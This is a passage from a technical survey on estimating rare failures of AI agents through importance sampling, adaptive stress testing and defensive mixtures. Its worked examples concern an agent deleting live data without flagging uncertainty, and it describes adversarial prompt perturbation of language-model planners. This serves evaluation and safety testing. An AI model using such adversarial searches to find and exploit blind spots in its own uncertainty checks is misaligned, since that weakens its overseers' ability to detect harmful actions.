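A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a tester can copy promising answers before they are complete. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, guide this process with a learned *twist function*, which estimates from the text so far how strongly the finished answer will show the target property. Unlike a severity score, the twist function can be high for a partial answer that doesn't yet look bad.

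Learning the twist is hard when the target is rare, because the training samples contain few successes. In *Foresight* (2026), which studies rare events in molecules, one existing method for learning a twist received no training signal on a small molecule. *Foresight* instead uses examples of the target state, so the tester must already have some.

Intermediate levels could help, since milder events provide more successes from which to learn a twist. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng, 2026) combines levels with twists. The same four researchers, with Gustavo Didier, later class this method among those that construct a special proposal and typically need an extra procedure to learn that proposal.

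The later paper, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), avoids the learning step. Its method sorts unfinished answers into groups at regular intervals and gives each group about the same number of copies. If a group with a total weight of 0.01 receives ten copies, each copy has a weight of 0.001. Common kinds of answer lose copies but keep their total weight, so the estimate of m is unbiased however the tester forms the groups.

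Poor groups still make the estimate imprecise. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model produced a toxic story from a given opening, about 1.2 times in 100,000. They repeated each method 40 times with 14,336 samples:

| How the method chose which answers to copy | Estimates of zero | Efficiency compared with plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 91% | 0.18 |
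| Toxicity of the text so far | 6% | 0.38 |
| Internal activations, then toxicity | 3% | 2.16 |

Scoring the text so far was worse than random testing, because early text poorly predicts what will follow. Grouping early text by the model's internal activations helped, but only by a factor of two. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo produced fewer estimates of zero than plain Monte Carlo would have, but its estimates varied more, with a standard deviation of 4.3 in 100,000 compared with a calculated 2.9 for plain Monte Carlo.

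The weighted samples can also be reused for other definitions of failure. With a different story opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event over six times as common. The twisted method's error rose from 8% to 61% because it had concentrated on the original event. The best weighted ensemble's error was about 1%. Someone testing an agent could likewise compare several flag thresholds without rerunning the agent, as long as the flag doesn't change what the agent does next.

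## Adaptive stress testing and adversarial scenario search

Importance sampling and splitting estimate the probability of a rare event. A tester who doesn't yet know how an agent fails may first want examples of failures, preferably ones that could plausibly happen in use. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for such examples. An algorithm called the adversary chooses disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors, one step at a time, and tries to find the most likely sequence that makes the agent fail.

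Likelihood matters because an adversary with enough freedom can make almost any system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves across the road at the last moment. The car under test can't avoid the collision, so developers learn little from the crash unless real drivers swerve like that fairly often.

### How the reward works

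Lee and colleagues set up the search as a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning. At each step, the adversary observes the simulator's state s, picks a disturbance x and receives the reward log p(x|s), where p(x|s) is the probability of that disturbance in real use. When the run ends, it receives one more reward:

- a fixed bonus of zero or more if the system failed,
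- −d if the system did not fail, where d measures how far the run stayed from failure, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the summed step rewards rank whole runs by how likely they are. Suppose either of two sequences of five gusts would bring an aircraft down. In the first, every gust has a probability of 1%, and the logarithms add up to −23.0. In the second, one gust has a probability of 0.1% and the other four have a probability of 90% each, for a total of −7.3. The second sequence ranks higher because it is more likely overall, even though it contains the rarest single gust.

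The difference between the two final rewards must outweigh these sums, or the adversary would score best by doing nothing unusual. The distance d also guides the search before it has found any failure, as the severity score does in splitting. Every failure earns the same bonus regardless of severity, so once the search has found one, it looks only for likelier versions of it.

### Tree search

Lee and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from programs that play Go. It builds a tree of disturbance sequences by repeating these steps:

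1. Start at the root and follow the tree. At each point, take the disturbance with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N/n), where Q is the average reward that followed it so far, N is the number of visits to this point and n is the number of times the search has tried this disturbance.
2. If the point has few branches for its number of visits, add a new random disturbance before choosing.
3. On leaving the tree, finish the run with random disturbances drawn from the reference distribution.
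4. Add up the rewards and update Q for every disturbance along the path.

The square-root term makes the search return to options it has barely tried. Suppose the search has visited a point 100 times, and one gust has an average reward of −40 after 50 tries while another has −60 after two. With c set to 100, as in the aircraft tests, they score about −10 and 92, so the search tries the second gust again. The limit in step 2 stops the search from constantly adding new gusts and never returning to a promising one. Lee and colleagues allowed about 0.5 × N^0.85 branches after N visits, or 25 after 100 visits.

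The search doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state. The adversary can choose the random number generator's seed at each step and return to an earlier situation by replaying the same seeds from the start. A tester could use this method on a software agent whose complete state is hard to save, as long as the replay also reproduces the agent's outputs.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

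Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary controlled how the simulated pilots flew before they responded to an instruction. The pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three.

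With two aircraft, the tree search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions, using 2,000 runs for each. With three aircraft, it found them from 25 of 100, using 1,000 runs for each. When Lee and colleagues gave plain Monte Carlo the same computing time as the tree search, it found no near-collisions.

In one failure, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the pilot obeyed an instruction to climb while below the other aircraft instead of above it. In another, three aircraft each received conflicting messages about which should climb, and none gained any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

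Other results were less useful. Some required a pilot to fly against the instruction during the delay, or to accelerate suddenly towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues say the sudden maneuvers are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots get earlier traffic alerts, which the simulator left out. The failure identified as most likely is so only under the tester's model of the disturbances.

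They also ran a *differential* search, which runs two systems with the same seeds and rewards cases where one fails and the other doesn't. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions. ACAS X had 28 near-collisions that its predecessor, TCAS, avoided, and these came from 10 starting positions. TCAS had 39 that ACAS X avoided, from 22 starting positions. The counts of starting positions are probably the fairer comparison, because runs from the same position can be nearly identical.

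Before replacing an agent's uncertainty signal, a tester could use a differential search to compare the old signal with the new one. The search would look for likely harmful mispredictions that the old signal flags and the new one misses.

### Pedestrians at a crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At every step, the adversary set each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and speed. The paper compared tree search with *deep reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network maps the simulator's state to a probability distribution over the next disturbance.

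| Pedestrians | Simulator steps per tree search | Simulator steps for deep reinforcement learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, starting 2 m from the lane's centre | 4.9 million | 800,000 | −131 | −62 |
| One, starting 4 m from the lane's centre | 18,500 | 800,000 | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

The step counts for tree search are averages up to the first collision. Koren and colleagues multiply them by 100 to represent the number needed for confidence in the result, and conclude that deep reinforcement learning needs less than 1% as many steps. But in the second row it needs 43% as many, even after that multiplication. For a single search, tree search needed far fewer steps than deep reinforcement learning in that case and more in the other two.

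The rewards favour deep reinforcement learning throughout, but they don't measure likelihood exactly. In place of log p(x|s), Koren and colleagues used −log(1 + M), where M is the disturbance's distance from its expected value, in standard deviations. This reward can rank runs in the wrong order. If disturbances are normally distributed, a run with one disturbance of five standard deviations is about 1,800 times less likely than a run with ten of one standard deviation each, yet it scores higher (−1.8 against −6.9). The reward also penalises the small sensor errors that tree search draws at every step. Setting those errors to zero would improve the first tree-search reward from −131 to −71.

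In two of the three cases, the pedestrian caused the collision by moving towards the car, so the developers had no reason to change the car. The second case revealed a fault: the car ignored anyone not yet on the road, so it reacted too late to a pedestrian walking almost straight across. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible. A search for an agent's misses needs a similar restriction. For example, if another program swaps the files just after the agent has checked them, the agent's prediction is wrong, but a better uncertainty signal could hardly have helped.

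### Errors in predicted flight paths

The failure can also be a wrong prediction. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested a program that predicts an aircraft's path from its planned route and the winds. The autopilot's instructions depend on this prediction. The adversary chose 12 waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles and the wind at each. A predicted turn counted as a failure if its stated length differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius.

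This test needs no real or simulated flight, because it checks whether the prediction contradicts itself. An agent's predictions sometimes allow similar checks, for example when it predicts that it will delete 200 of 500 files and leave 350. Such checks can't catch a prediction that is consistent but wrong, such as the prediction that deleting a directory of old test files is safe.

The predictor processes a whole route at once, so Moss and colleagues moved all rewards to the end of the run. To favor severe errors, they defined d as 100 × log(10 feet/largest error), which is negative for a failure. The reward is log p − d, multiplied by 100 if the run fails. This multiplier helps the search only when the error is large enough to make log p − d positive. Otherwise, it lowers the reward for a failure. For example, if log p is −200, an error of 9 feet gives a reward of about −211, while an error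 of 20 feet, which is a failure, gives about −13,000.

Each method had 5,000 runs:

| Method | Failures | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random routes from a navigation database | 0 | none |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 5 | run 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | run 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | run 61 |

The 4,394 failures include fewer separate faults, because many came from two identical waypoints in a row, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge that some cases differ only slightly. But only adaptive stress testing found failures where the waypoints were close without being identical. In one, they were 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn continued about three nautical miles past its intended end.

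The comparison with the cross-entropy method is less informative because that method's initial proposal distribution placed waypoints an average of one nautical mile apart, compared with 50 in the reference distribution. The failures it found were therefore extremely unlikely in real use.

Moss and colleagues did not determine which errors would be harmful because, they say, that would require simulating the full flight management system. The predictor also had no uncertainty signal. Their study therefore shows how to search for mispredictions, but not how to search for harmful ones that an uncertainty signal fails to flag.

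### Finding more than one kind of failure

The reward causes the search to find the same failure repeatedly. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, point out that with enough training, all the top results will be minor variations of the best one. Testers often run separate searches from different starting points, but each tree search then has to learn from scratch.

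Another remedy is to change the reward. In their survey, Corso and colleagues describe adding coverage terms that encourage the search to explore. One simple version gives each failure a bonus proportional to how much it differs from the nearest failure already found.

Suppose the search has found a miss in which a link to live data is named "old-tests". Renaming the link "test-backup" gives another miss with a log-likelihood of −7.7. A different miss, in which the agent deletes a settings file that another program needs, has a log-likelihood of −10. The original reward ranks the renamed link higher. If the reward adds a bonus of five times the difference from the first miss, and that difference is 0.1 for the renamed link and 0.9 for the settings file, the totals are −7.2 and −5.5, and the settings file ranks first.

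The measure of difference should compare kinds of mistake, since comparing file names would make every renamed link count as new. The bonus should apply only to failures, because otherwise the search could earn it with strange but harmless runs. With the bonus, the top result may no longer be the most likely failure, so the tester should report each failure's original log-likelihood separately.

### Stress-testing language-model planners

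*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applies tree search to language models that choose actions for a simulated car, a robot or a lunar lander. In most of the experiments, small open models drove the car on a highway. The model read a description of the nearby cars and chose to accelerate, slow down, change lanes or carry on.

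The search froze the simulation at one moment and altered the description. The adversary could ask for cautious or aggressive driving, remove the examples of past decisions, add sensor noise, shuffle the details, or remove the position, speed, acceleration or lane data. These choices gave 240 possible prompts. The model answered each tested prompt five times, and the search stored the answers so a repeated prompt always gave the same result.

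Chakraborty and colleagues compared three objectives. If C_a of the N answers choose action a, they are:

- entropy, proportional to −Σ (C_a/N) log(C_a/N),
- action diversity, proportional to Π (1 − C_a/N),
- negative reward, which is minus the average reward that the simulator gives for the chosen actions.

The first two objectives, entropy and diversity, run from 0, when all five answers agree, to 1, when all five differ. With three answers for one action and two for another, entropy is about 0.4 and diversity is about 0.7. The third objective depends on speed and collisions instead of agreement.

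At each step, the adversary's reward was the change in the objective, so the rewards along a path add up to the final prompt's score. The reward had no likelihood term, so the adversary was penalized no more for losing all the position data than for shuffling the sentences. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest penalizing failures of sensors that seldom fail, but the method as tested finds bad prompts without accounting for how likely they are.

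Across 20 highway scenes, in large searches that covered nearly all the prompts, Llama, the smallest model, chose at least three different actions on about 60% of prompts, compared with 24% for Qwen, a more capable model. Smaller searches, which covered about a quarter of the prompts, found such disagreement at similar rates. With the entropy objective, the average rate was 45% for smaller searches that tried longer sequences of changes and 47% for those that stopped earlier, compared with 46% for the large searches. The smaller searches therefore gave a fair picture of each model, but a random quarter of the prompts should give about the same rate.

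The experiments in the other two settings were preliminary and used Qwen. The robot had to cross an area with 20 moving people. Its actions were velocities, so the search measured uncertainty by the average distance between the five answers. Many altered prompts made the model steer away from its goal, turn towards people or exceed the speed limit. For the lunar lander, the search used negative reward. In one scene, removing the position data consistently led to poor actions.

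### An objective that targets misses

Entropy and action diversity reward high uncertainty, but a miss is a harmful misprediction with low uncertainty. In one highway scene, Llama chose to accelerate all five times when the prompt asked for aggressive driving, contained noise, and lacked position, acceleration and lane data. It chose to slow down all five times when the prompt asked for cautious driving, had no examples, and shuffled the details. Both prompts score zero for diversity, so a search that rewards diversity would pass over them even if one of the decisions caused a crash.

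Chakraborty and colleagues name consistent choices that lead to critical failures as one of their targets. Their negative-reward objective comes closest to capturing such choices, and for Llama it tended to uncover more distinct, confident decisions than the other two objectives. But it gives five identical harmful actions the same score as five different, equally harmful ones, even though the different actions would raise an uncertainty flag. It also measures reward only one step ahead. When they used the results to choose prompts for Qwen over ten full drives, some prompts earned high rewards at each step and then led to high-speed crashes. Choosing prompts by entropy did not clearly raise or lower the reward.

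An objective for misses can reuse the two margins from the severity score for splitting, with the same thresholds of 0.5. The distance from a miss is then

d = max(0, 0.5 − damage, signal − 0.5),

and the total reward for a run is

Σ log p(x_t | s_t) + B × [1 if the run is a miss, otherwise 0] − c × d.

The table applies this to the deletion example, with B and c both set to 100:

| Run | Probability of the disturbances | Log-likelihood | Damage | Signal | d | Total reward |
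|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directory without links | 0.999 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.5 | −50.0 |
| Link to live data with a telling name | 0.0005 | −7.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −37.6 |
| Link to live data with a harmless-looking name | 0.0005 | −7.6 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0 | 92.4 |
| The same link, plus an unrelated network fault | 0.0000005 | −14.5 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0 | 85.5 |

The two misses rank first, and the likelihood term places the simpler one above the one with an unnecessary network fault. Without the bonus B, a likelier run with a signal of 0.51 could score higher than a real miss, because its distance penalty would be only 1. Replacing signal − 0.5 with 0.5 − signal, and giving the bonus for catches instead, makes the search look for harmful mispredictions that the signal flags.

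None of the four stress-testing studies uses this objective. Lee et al., Koren et al. and Moss et al. did not examine an uncertainty signal, and Chakraborty et al. searched for uncertainty and for low reward separately. The uncertainty scores in Chakraborty et al. also measure disagreement about which action to take, while a miss depends on the agent's confidence in what the action will do.

The tester still has to decide which disturbances the adversary can use. Altered information is a promising choice. *AgentPerturb* (2026) corrupted software agents' inputs in fixed ways, without a search, and found that the agents often passed on unverified information without recognising anything wrong. The likelihood term matters more for stranger disturbances, such as the obfuscated wordings of planning problems that *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026)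 optimises until even strong planners fail. Few users would write such requests, so a search for likely misses should rank them low.

The likelihood should also include the agent's randomness. Lipkis and Agogino note that adaptive stress testing assumes the system is deterministic or that the tester can make it so. Suppose the uncertainty signal is the disagreement among five answers, and the agent gives a certain wrong answer 70% of the time. All five answers will then be that wrong answer in 17% of cases. A search over thousands of prompts will accumulate these chance agreements, and if it reuses stored answers, they will appear to happen every time. The tester can rerun each miss with fresh answers and add the logarithm of the share that remain misses to its score, which lowers the score by 1.8 in this example. A situation that always produces a miss will then rank above an equally likely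 one that produces a miss only occasionally.

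## Turning the results of a search into an estimate

Suppose a search finds 200 directories in which the agent deletes live data without raising a flag. The tester may know how common each directory is in real use, which gives p(x). But the importance weight p(x)/q(x) also requires the probability that the search would test that directory, q(x), which the tester doesn't know. The search selected each directory based on earlier test results, so calculating q(x) would require summing the probabilities of every possible sequence of tests that leads to it. A search with no randomness tests the same directories every time and can never reach the others, so it violates the support condition.

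The raw counts can't replace the weights because they depend on what the search looks for. A search for harmful mispredictions with a low uncertainty signal finds almost only misses, so its raw miss rate is close to 100%, while a search for high uncertainty on the same agent finds mostly catches and has a raw miss rate near zero. The share of runs that fail can't replace the weights either, because the search inflates it. When researchers stress-tested the flight-path predictor, 88% of the search's runs failed, compared with 0.1% of random runs.

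Adaptive stress testing gives each failure a likelihood, which Lee and colleagues use to rank failures. But Lipkis and Agogino warn that this likelihood is not a failure probability, and that people can easily mistake it for evidence of exceptionally low risk. For continuous disturbances, it is a probability density for one exact sequence, so its size depends on the units. Recording a sequence of ten gusts in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second divides the density by 3.6¹⁰, or about 366,000, without changing the risk.

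### What found failures prove on their own

A single miss disproves the claim that an agent never deletes live data without a flag. If the possible situations are discrete and the tester knows their probabilities, a set of misses also gives a lower bound on m, the frequency of misses. Suppose a search finds three requests that always lead to a miss, and they occur 2, 1 and 0.5 times in a million tasks. Then m is at least 3.5 in a million. Each request counts once, however many times the search found it. If only half of the repeated runs of a request end in a miss, about half of that request's probability counts.

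This doesn't work directly for continuous settings, because a gust of exactly 4.2 units has a probability of zero. The tester first has to show that a range of similar gusts causes failures, for example by testing random gusts from that range.

The lower bound on m gives no useful bound on the miss rate r, because r = m/e and the search has not measured e, the frequency of harmful mispredictions. If m is 3.5 in a million, the miss rate is 100% when e is also 3.5 in a million, but 1% when e is 350 in a million. Searching for catches as well doesn't give a useful bound either, since any number of misses and catches may remain unfound.

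The tester can narrow the range for m by also sampling at random from the other situations. If 10,000 random draws produce no misses, the 95% upper limit for misses in those situations is about 300 in a million. The total is then between 3.5 and roughly 300 in a million. The lower limit comes from the search, but the upper limit is no better than random testing alone would give.

### Fresh draws from a proposal built around the failures

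The soundest way to get an estimate is to use the found failures only to design a proposal, then test on new cases:

1. Search for misses and for catches, and group the results by cause.
2. For each group, build a distribution that produces similar cases.
3. Mix these distributions with a share of draws from the reference distribution, and fix all the shares.
4. Draw new cases from the mixture, run them and record every result, including the harmless ones.
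5. Weight each case by p(x)/q(x), where q(x) is its probability under the whole mixture.

The estimate excludes the cases found in the original search. A poor search makes the result less precise but doesn't bias m or e, because the tester knows the probability of every new draw.

The reference draws in step 3 make this a *defensive mixture*, a technique that Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed as protection against a badly chosen proposal. Suppose 10% of the draws come from p and 90% from a distribution g built around the found failures. Then q(x) = 0.1p(x) + 0.9g(x), which is never less than 0.1p(x), so no weight can exceed 10:

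| Case | Probability under p | Probability under g | Weight if all draws come from g | Weight with 10% from p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to a found failure | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 |
| Ordinary task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 100,000 | 10 |
| Task that g can't produce | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | never drawn | 10 |

The protection raises the weights of cases similar to the found failures by only about 11%. Hesterberg shows that when a share λ of the samples comes from the reference distribution, the variance is at most 1/λ times that of plain Monte Carlo, which is ten times with a 10% share and twice with a 50% share. He generally uses shares between 10% and 50%, choosing larger shares for harder problems.

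A cap of 10 still allows one surprise to change the estimated miss rate completely. Suppose the searches have found two risky kinds of directory. Kind A makes up 1 in 10,000 real tasks and kind B makes up 4 in 10,000. The tester draws 10,000 new cases, with 45% from each kind and 10% from the reference distribution, and gets these results:

| Kind of task | Draws | Weight | Harmful mispredictions | Misses | Weighted harmful mispredictions | Weighted misses |
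|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,500 | 0.00022 | 2,250 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 4,500 | 0.00089 | 2,250 | 225 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| All others | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated miss rate is 0.6/2.5, or 24%. A single miss among the 1,000 ordinary tasks would add 10 to both totals and raise the estimate to 85%. The 24% is a good estimate for the two known kinds, but the evidence about everything else comes from 1,000 random tests.

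Using the whole mixture to compute the weights matters because a reference draw of kind A, if weighted using p alone, would have a weight of 1, about 4,500 times the weight of the other kind A cases. Under the whole mixture, every kind A case has the same weight, whichever part of the mixture produced it.

Hesterberg's application shows why each cause of failure should have its own component. A power company wanted to know how often it would run out of oil in winter, which happened in about 0.3% of simulated winters. A shortage could build up in December, January, February or any combination of them, so he used seven components, one for each combination, and took half of the draws from the reference distribution. For the same number of runs, this reduced the variance of the estimated shortage probability by a factor of about 55 compared with plain Monte Carlo. A simpler mixture with one component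 for all shortages reduced it by a factor of about 12.

The tester can set the component shares with a small pilot sample. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) uses the pilot to find the shares that minimise the estimated variance, then draws a new sample for the final estimate. Choosing the shares and estimating the probability from the same sample can introduce bias. Hesterberg describes an extreme case in which the design that looks best draws only cases the tester has already seen.

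He and Owen also recommend a minimum share for every component, because we may undervalue a component if the pilot sample includes few draws from it. In their analysis, with ten components and 1,000 draws, requiring at least ten draws from each component raises the smallest achievable variance by at most 10%.

The proposal can also come from a risk predictor trained on failures, like the one Uesato and colleagues used. They took the square root of the predicted risk, and using a smaller exponent gives more protection if the predictor underestimates some risks. With the square root, a failure with a predicted risk of 1 in 10,000 counts 100 times as much in the estimate as a failure the predictor was certain of. With the fourth root, it counts only ten times as much.

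### The NASA study

Lipkis and Agogino report that their method finds rare failures quickly and estimates how likely they are. Multi-agent systems are part of their motivation, but their only experiment simulates a single aircraft landing in gusty wind. The aircraft starts close to the runway's centre line, ten random gusts push it sideways, and it fails if it lands more than one unit from the centre. It doesn't steer, so a formula gives the exact failure probability, about 4.0 in 10 trillion.

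A reinforcement learning algorithm first used 25,000 runs to learn which gusts lead to the most likely failure from each position. Lipkis and Agogino then simulated 10 million new runs. Each gust came from the reference distribution with 5% probability, and otherwise from a version of it shifted by the learned amount. The weighted estimate of the failure probability was 3.3 in 10 trillion, 19% below the true value, with a reported standard error of 1.4 in 10 trillion. The estimate took 400 times as many runs as the search, but plain Monte Carlo would have needed more than 10 trillion for a similar error.

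However, the reported standard error is much too small. The procedure skews the gusts but draws the starting position from its ordinary distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.1 units. In half of all failures, the aircraft starts more than about 0.53 units from the centre line, according to the formula for the failure probability. Only about one in 10 million ordinary starts is that far out. The sample should therefore contain only about one such run, and there is about a 40% chance that it contains none, even though these runs account for half of the failure probability. Even with the best possible choice of gusts, the true standard error would be roughly three times the failure probability.

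Skewing the starting position as well would solve this. For such a simple problem, a proposal that shifts both the start and the gusts towards the two edges could reduce the error to 10% in about 840 runs. A tester of software agents could make the same mistake by skewing only what happens during a task and drawing the initial files and permissions from ordinary use.

The 5% share of reference draws also gives less protection than it seems to, because it applies to each gust separately. It caps the weight of a single gust at 20, but the weight of a ten-gust run only at 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion. Drawing 5% of whole runs from the reference distribution would cap every run's weight at 20. Lipkis and Agogino do recommend choosing once per run when a proposal combines several found failures, because pushes to the left and to the right would cancel out if the proposal switched between them within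 a run.

They acknowledge that incomplete learning consistently causes underestimates and that longer runs make the estimates worse. Their follow-up, *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025), replaces the weighted draws with a Markov chain that starts from a failure already found. The chain samples from a series of distributions between ordinary runs and failures, much as subset simulation does. The method estimates the logarithm of the failure probability.

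They tested it on a drone that drifts below a safe altitude with a probability of 9.9 in a trillion. Using 100,000 runs for the search and another 10 million for the estimate, they estimated the probability at 8.6 in a trillion, with a standard error equivalent to a factor of about 1.8. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimated logarithm of the probability was too high by 0.7 standard errors on average. The drone always starts from the same altitude, so the problem with starting positions did not arise in this test.

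### Recording the probability of every step in the search

A tester can also make the search random and use its runs in the estimate. At each step t, the search gives every possible next test x a probability q_t(x), draws one test according to these probabilities, and records its probability. It can then use the result to change the probabilities for the next step. The estimate weights each miss by p(x)/q_t(x), using the probability recorded when the test was drawn.

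This works even though each step depends on the earlier ones. By the importance sampling identity, the weighted result at step t has an expected value of m whatever happened before, so the average over all steps does too. Marchant and Rubinstein rely on the same property for their adaptive labelling method. The support condition must hold at every step, and the estimate must include the runs without failures.

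The tester should also set the number of runs in advance. Suppose a system fails on average once in 1,000 random runs, and a tester stops at the first failure and estimates the failure rate as one divided by the number of runs. The average estimate would be almost seven times the true rate, because early failures produce very high estimates.

Many searches always run the test with the highest score, but a tester can replace that rule with a random choice. Moss and colleagues describe a version of their search that raises each score to the power 1/τ and draws tests in proportion to the result. The setting τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the search favours high scores. For three equally common kinds of task with scores of 8, 4 and 1, the probabilities and weights are:

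| Score | Probability at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 0.25 | Weight at τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.5% | 0.54 | 94.1% | 0.35 |
| 4 | 30.8% | 1.1 | 5.9% | 5.7 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 4.3 | 0.02% | 1,450 |

Lowering the temperature brings the search closer to always picking the top score, but makes the weights of low-scoring tasks very large. Adding a 10% share of reference draws at every step limits the weights to 10 here too. *Active Testing* sets a minimum probability for every case for the same reason.

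A tester can already calculate the selection probabilities for some searches, such as the failure search of Uesato and colleagues, which runs only the riskiest-looking position in each random batch. If a position has a higher predicted risk than a share F of all real positions, picking the riskiest-looking of n selects it n·F^(n−1) times as often as random testing would, and its weight is the inverse of that ratio. With batches of ten, a position with a higher predicted risk than 99% of the others has a weight of 0.11, and a position at the median has a weight of 51. Positions near the bottom have weights in the millions, so this search would also need a share of reference draws to give a usable estimate.

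The weights need a correction when the tester draws from a fixed pool and never tests the same case twice. Once a case leaves the pool, later steps can't draw it, which breaks the support condition. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) points out that ordinary weights are then biased, and that the bias need not disappear as the sample grows. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use the corrected weights from that line of work. For a pool of K cases and N draws, the weight of the jth draw is

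1 + (K − N)/(K − j) × (1/((K − j + 1)·q_j) − 1),

where q_j is the probability of that case when the tester drew it. Suppose a tester draws 100 cases from a pool of 1,000, and the first was ten times as likely as under a uniform choice. Its corrected weight is 0.19, compared with an ordinary weight of 0.1. If the tester eventually tests the whole pool, every corrected weight is 1, as it should be, because each case then counts once. The estimate describes the pool, so it applies to real use only if the pool is itself a random sample of real tasks.

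### Random samples within groups of known size

A tester who can't calculate the probability of an individual case may still know how common certain groups of cases are. The search can suggest how to divide the cases into such groups, or *strata*. The tester then samples at random within each stratum and weights each stratum's results by its share of real use. This is a special case of drawing from several distributions, in which the distributions don't overlap (He and Owen).

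Suppose a search keeps finding misses in directories that contain links to other locations. Such directories make up 2% of real deletion tasks. The tester samples 2,000 recorded tasks from each stratum and replays them in a sandbox:

| Stratum | Share of real use | Tasks tested | Harmful mispredictions | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With links | 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 30 |
| Without links | 98% | 2,000 | 4 | 1 |

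The frequency of misses is m = 0.02 × 30/2,000 + 0.98 × 1/2,000 = 0.00079. The frequency of harmful mispredictions is e = 0.02 × 40/2,000 + 0.98 × 4/2,000 = 0.00236. The miss rate, m/e, is therefore 33%, compared with a raw rate of 31/44, or 70%.

Including the search results in these counts would bias the estimate, even when the results belong to the right stratum. For example, adding 100 misses from the search to the tasks with links would raise the estimate from 33% to 52%. Those misses are not a representative sample of tasks with links, because the search ran until it found them.

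An error in the shares also makes the estimate wrong. If directories with links made up 4% of tasks, the miss rate would be 40%. The shares come from the reference distribution, so more testing within the strata can't correct them. As with the routine tasks in the earlier example, the few results in the large stratum affect the estimate most. One more miss among its four harmful mispredictions would raise the estimate to 54%, so that stratum needs many of the remaining tests even though the search found nothing there.

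### Estimating missing weights with a classifier

If the search kept no probabilities and the tester can't run new tests, the remaining option is to estimate the weights. The tester collects a sample of real tasks and trains a classifier to distinguish them from the tasks in the search. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that task x came from the real sample, the estimated weight is

w(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)) × (number of search tasks)/(number of real tasks).

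Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of search tasks and real tasks gives a task a probability c(x) = 0.2 of coming from real use. The task is then an estimated four times as likely to appear in the search as in real use, so it gets a weight of 0.25. Estimating weights this way is called *density-ratio estimation*. The real tasks don't need labels for harm, so they are easier to collect.

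The search sample has to include every task tried during the search, because weighting can change the mix of situations but cannot restore successes that the tester discarded. The classifier's features must also capture whatever the search selected for. For example, if the search favored directories with many links but the features cover only size and age, a directory full of links will be weighted like an ordinary one of the same size and age, and so will get too much weight.

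Even with good features, the estimated weights add a bias that more search runs won't remove. Multiplying every weight by the same factor doesn't change the estimated miss rate, but an error that affects misses and catches differently does. For example, if the true weighted totals are 10 misses and 90 catches, the miss rate is 10%, but a classifier that doubles the weights of only the misses raises the estimate to 20/110, or 18%. Such an error is likely because misses and catches often come from different kinds of task.

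The method is weakest for the rare cases that made the search necessary. Suppose the real sample contains 10,000 tasks, and none resembles the misses that the search found. Those misses might come from situations that occur once in 100,000 tasks or once in 10 million. The real sample would probably look the same either way, so it can't determine which of two weights that differ by a factor of 100 is right, and the estimated weight depends on how the classifier extrapolates.

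A tester can avoid weights by averaging a model's predictions over a pool of real tasks, similar to how Moss and colleagues averaged over a grid of landing conditions. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues note that the tester can then choose tests by any method, including a search with no randomness, but the model's errors directly affect the estimate.

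## Estimating rare failures of language models and agents

In the tests described so far, chance came mainly from the situation, such as a gust of wind or a link in a directory. An agent built on a language model adds another source of chance, because the model usually samples each token from a probability distribution. The same agent can therefore handle the same task well in 9,999 runs and badly in one.

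A failure can therefore be rare because the situation is unusual, even if the agent fails in it nearly every time. We can call this *input rarity*. With *output rarity*, the situation is ordinary and the agent fails only when it happens to pick an unlikely series of tokens. Both contribute to the frequency of misses:

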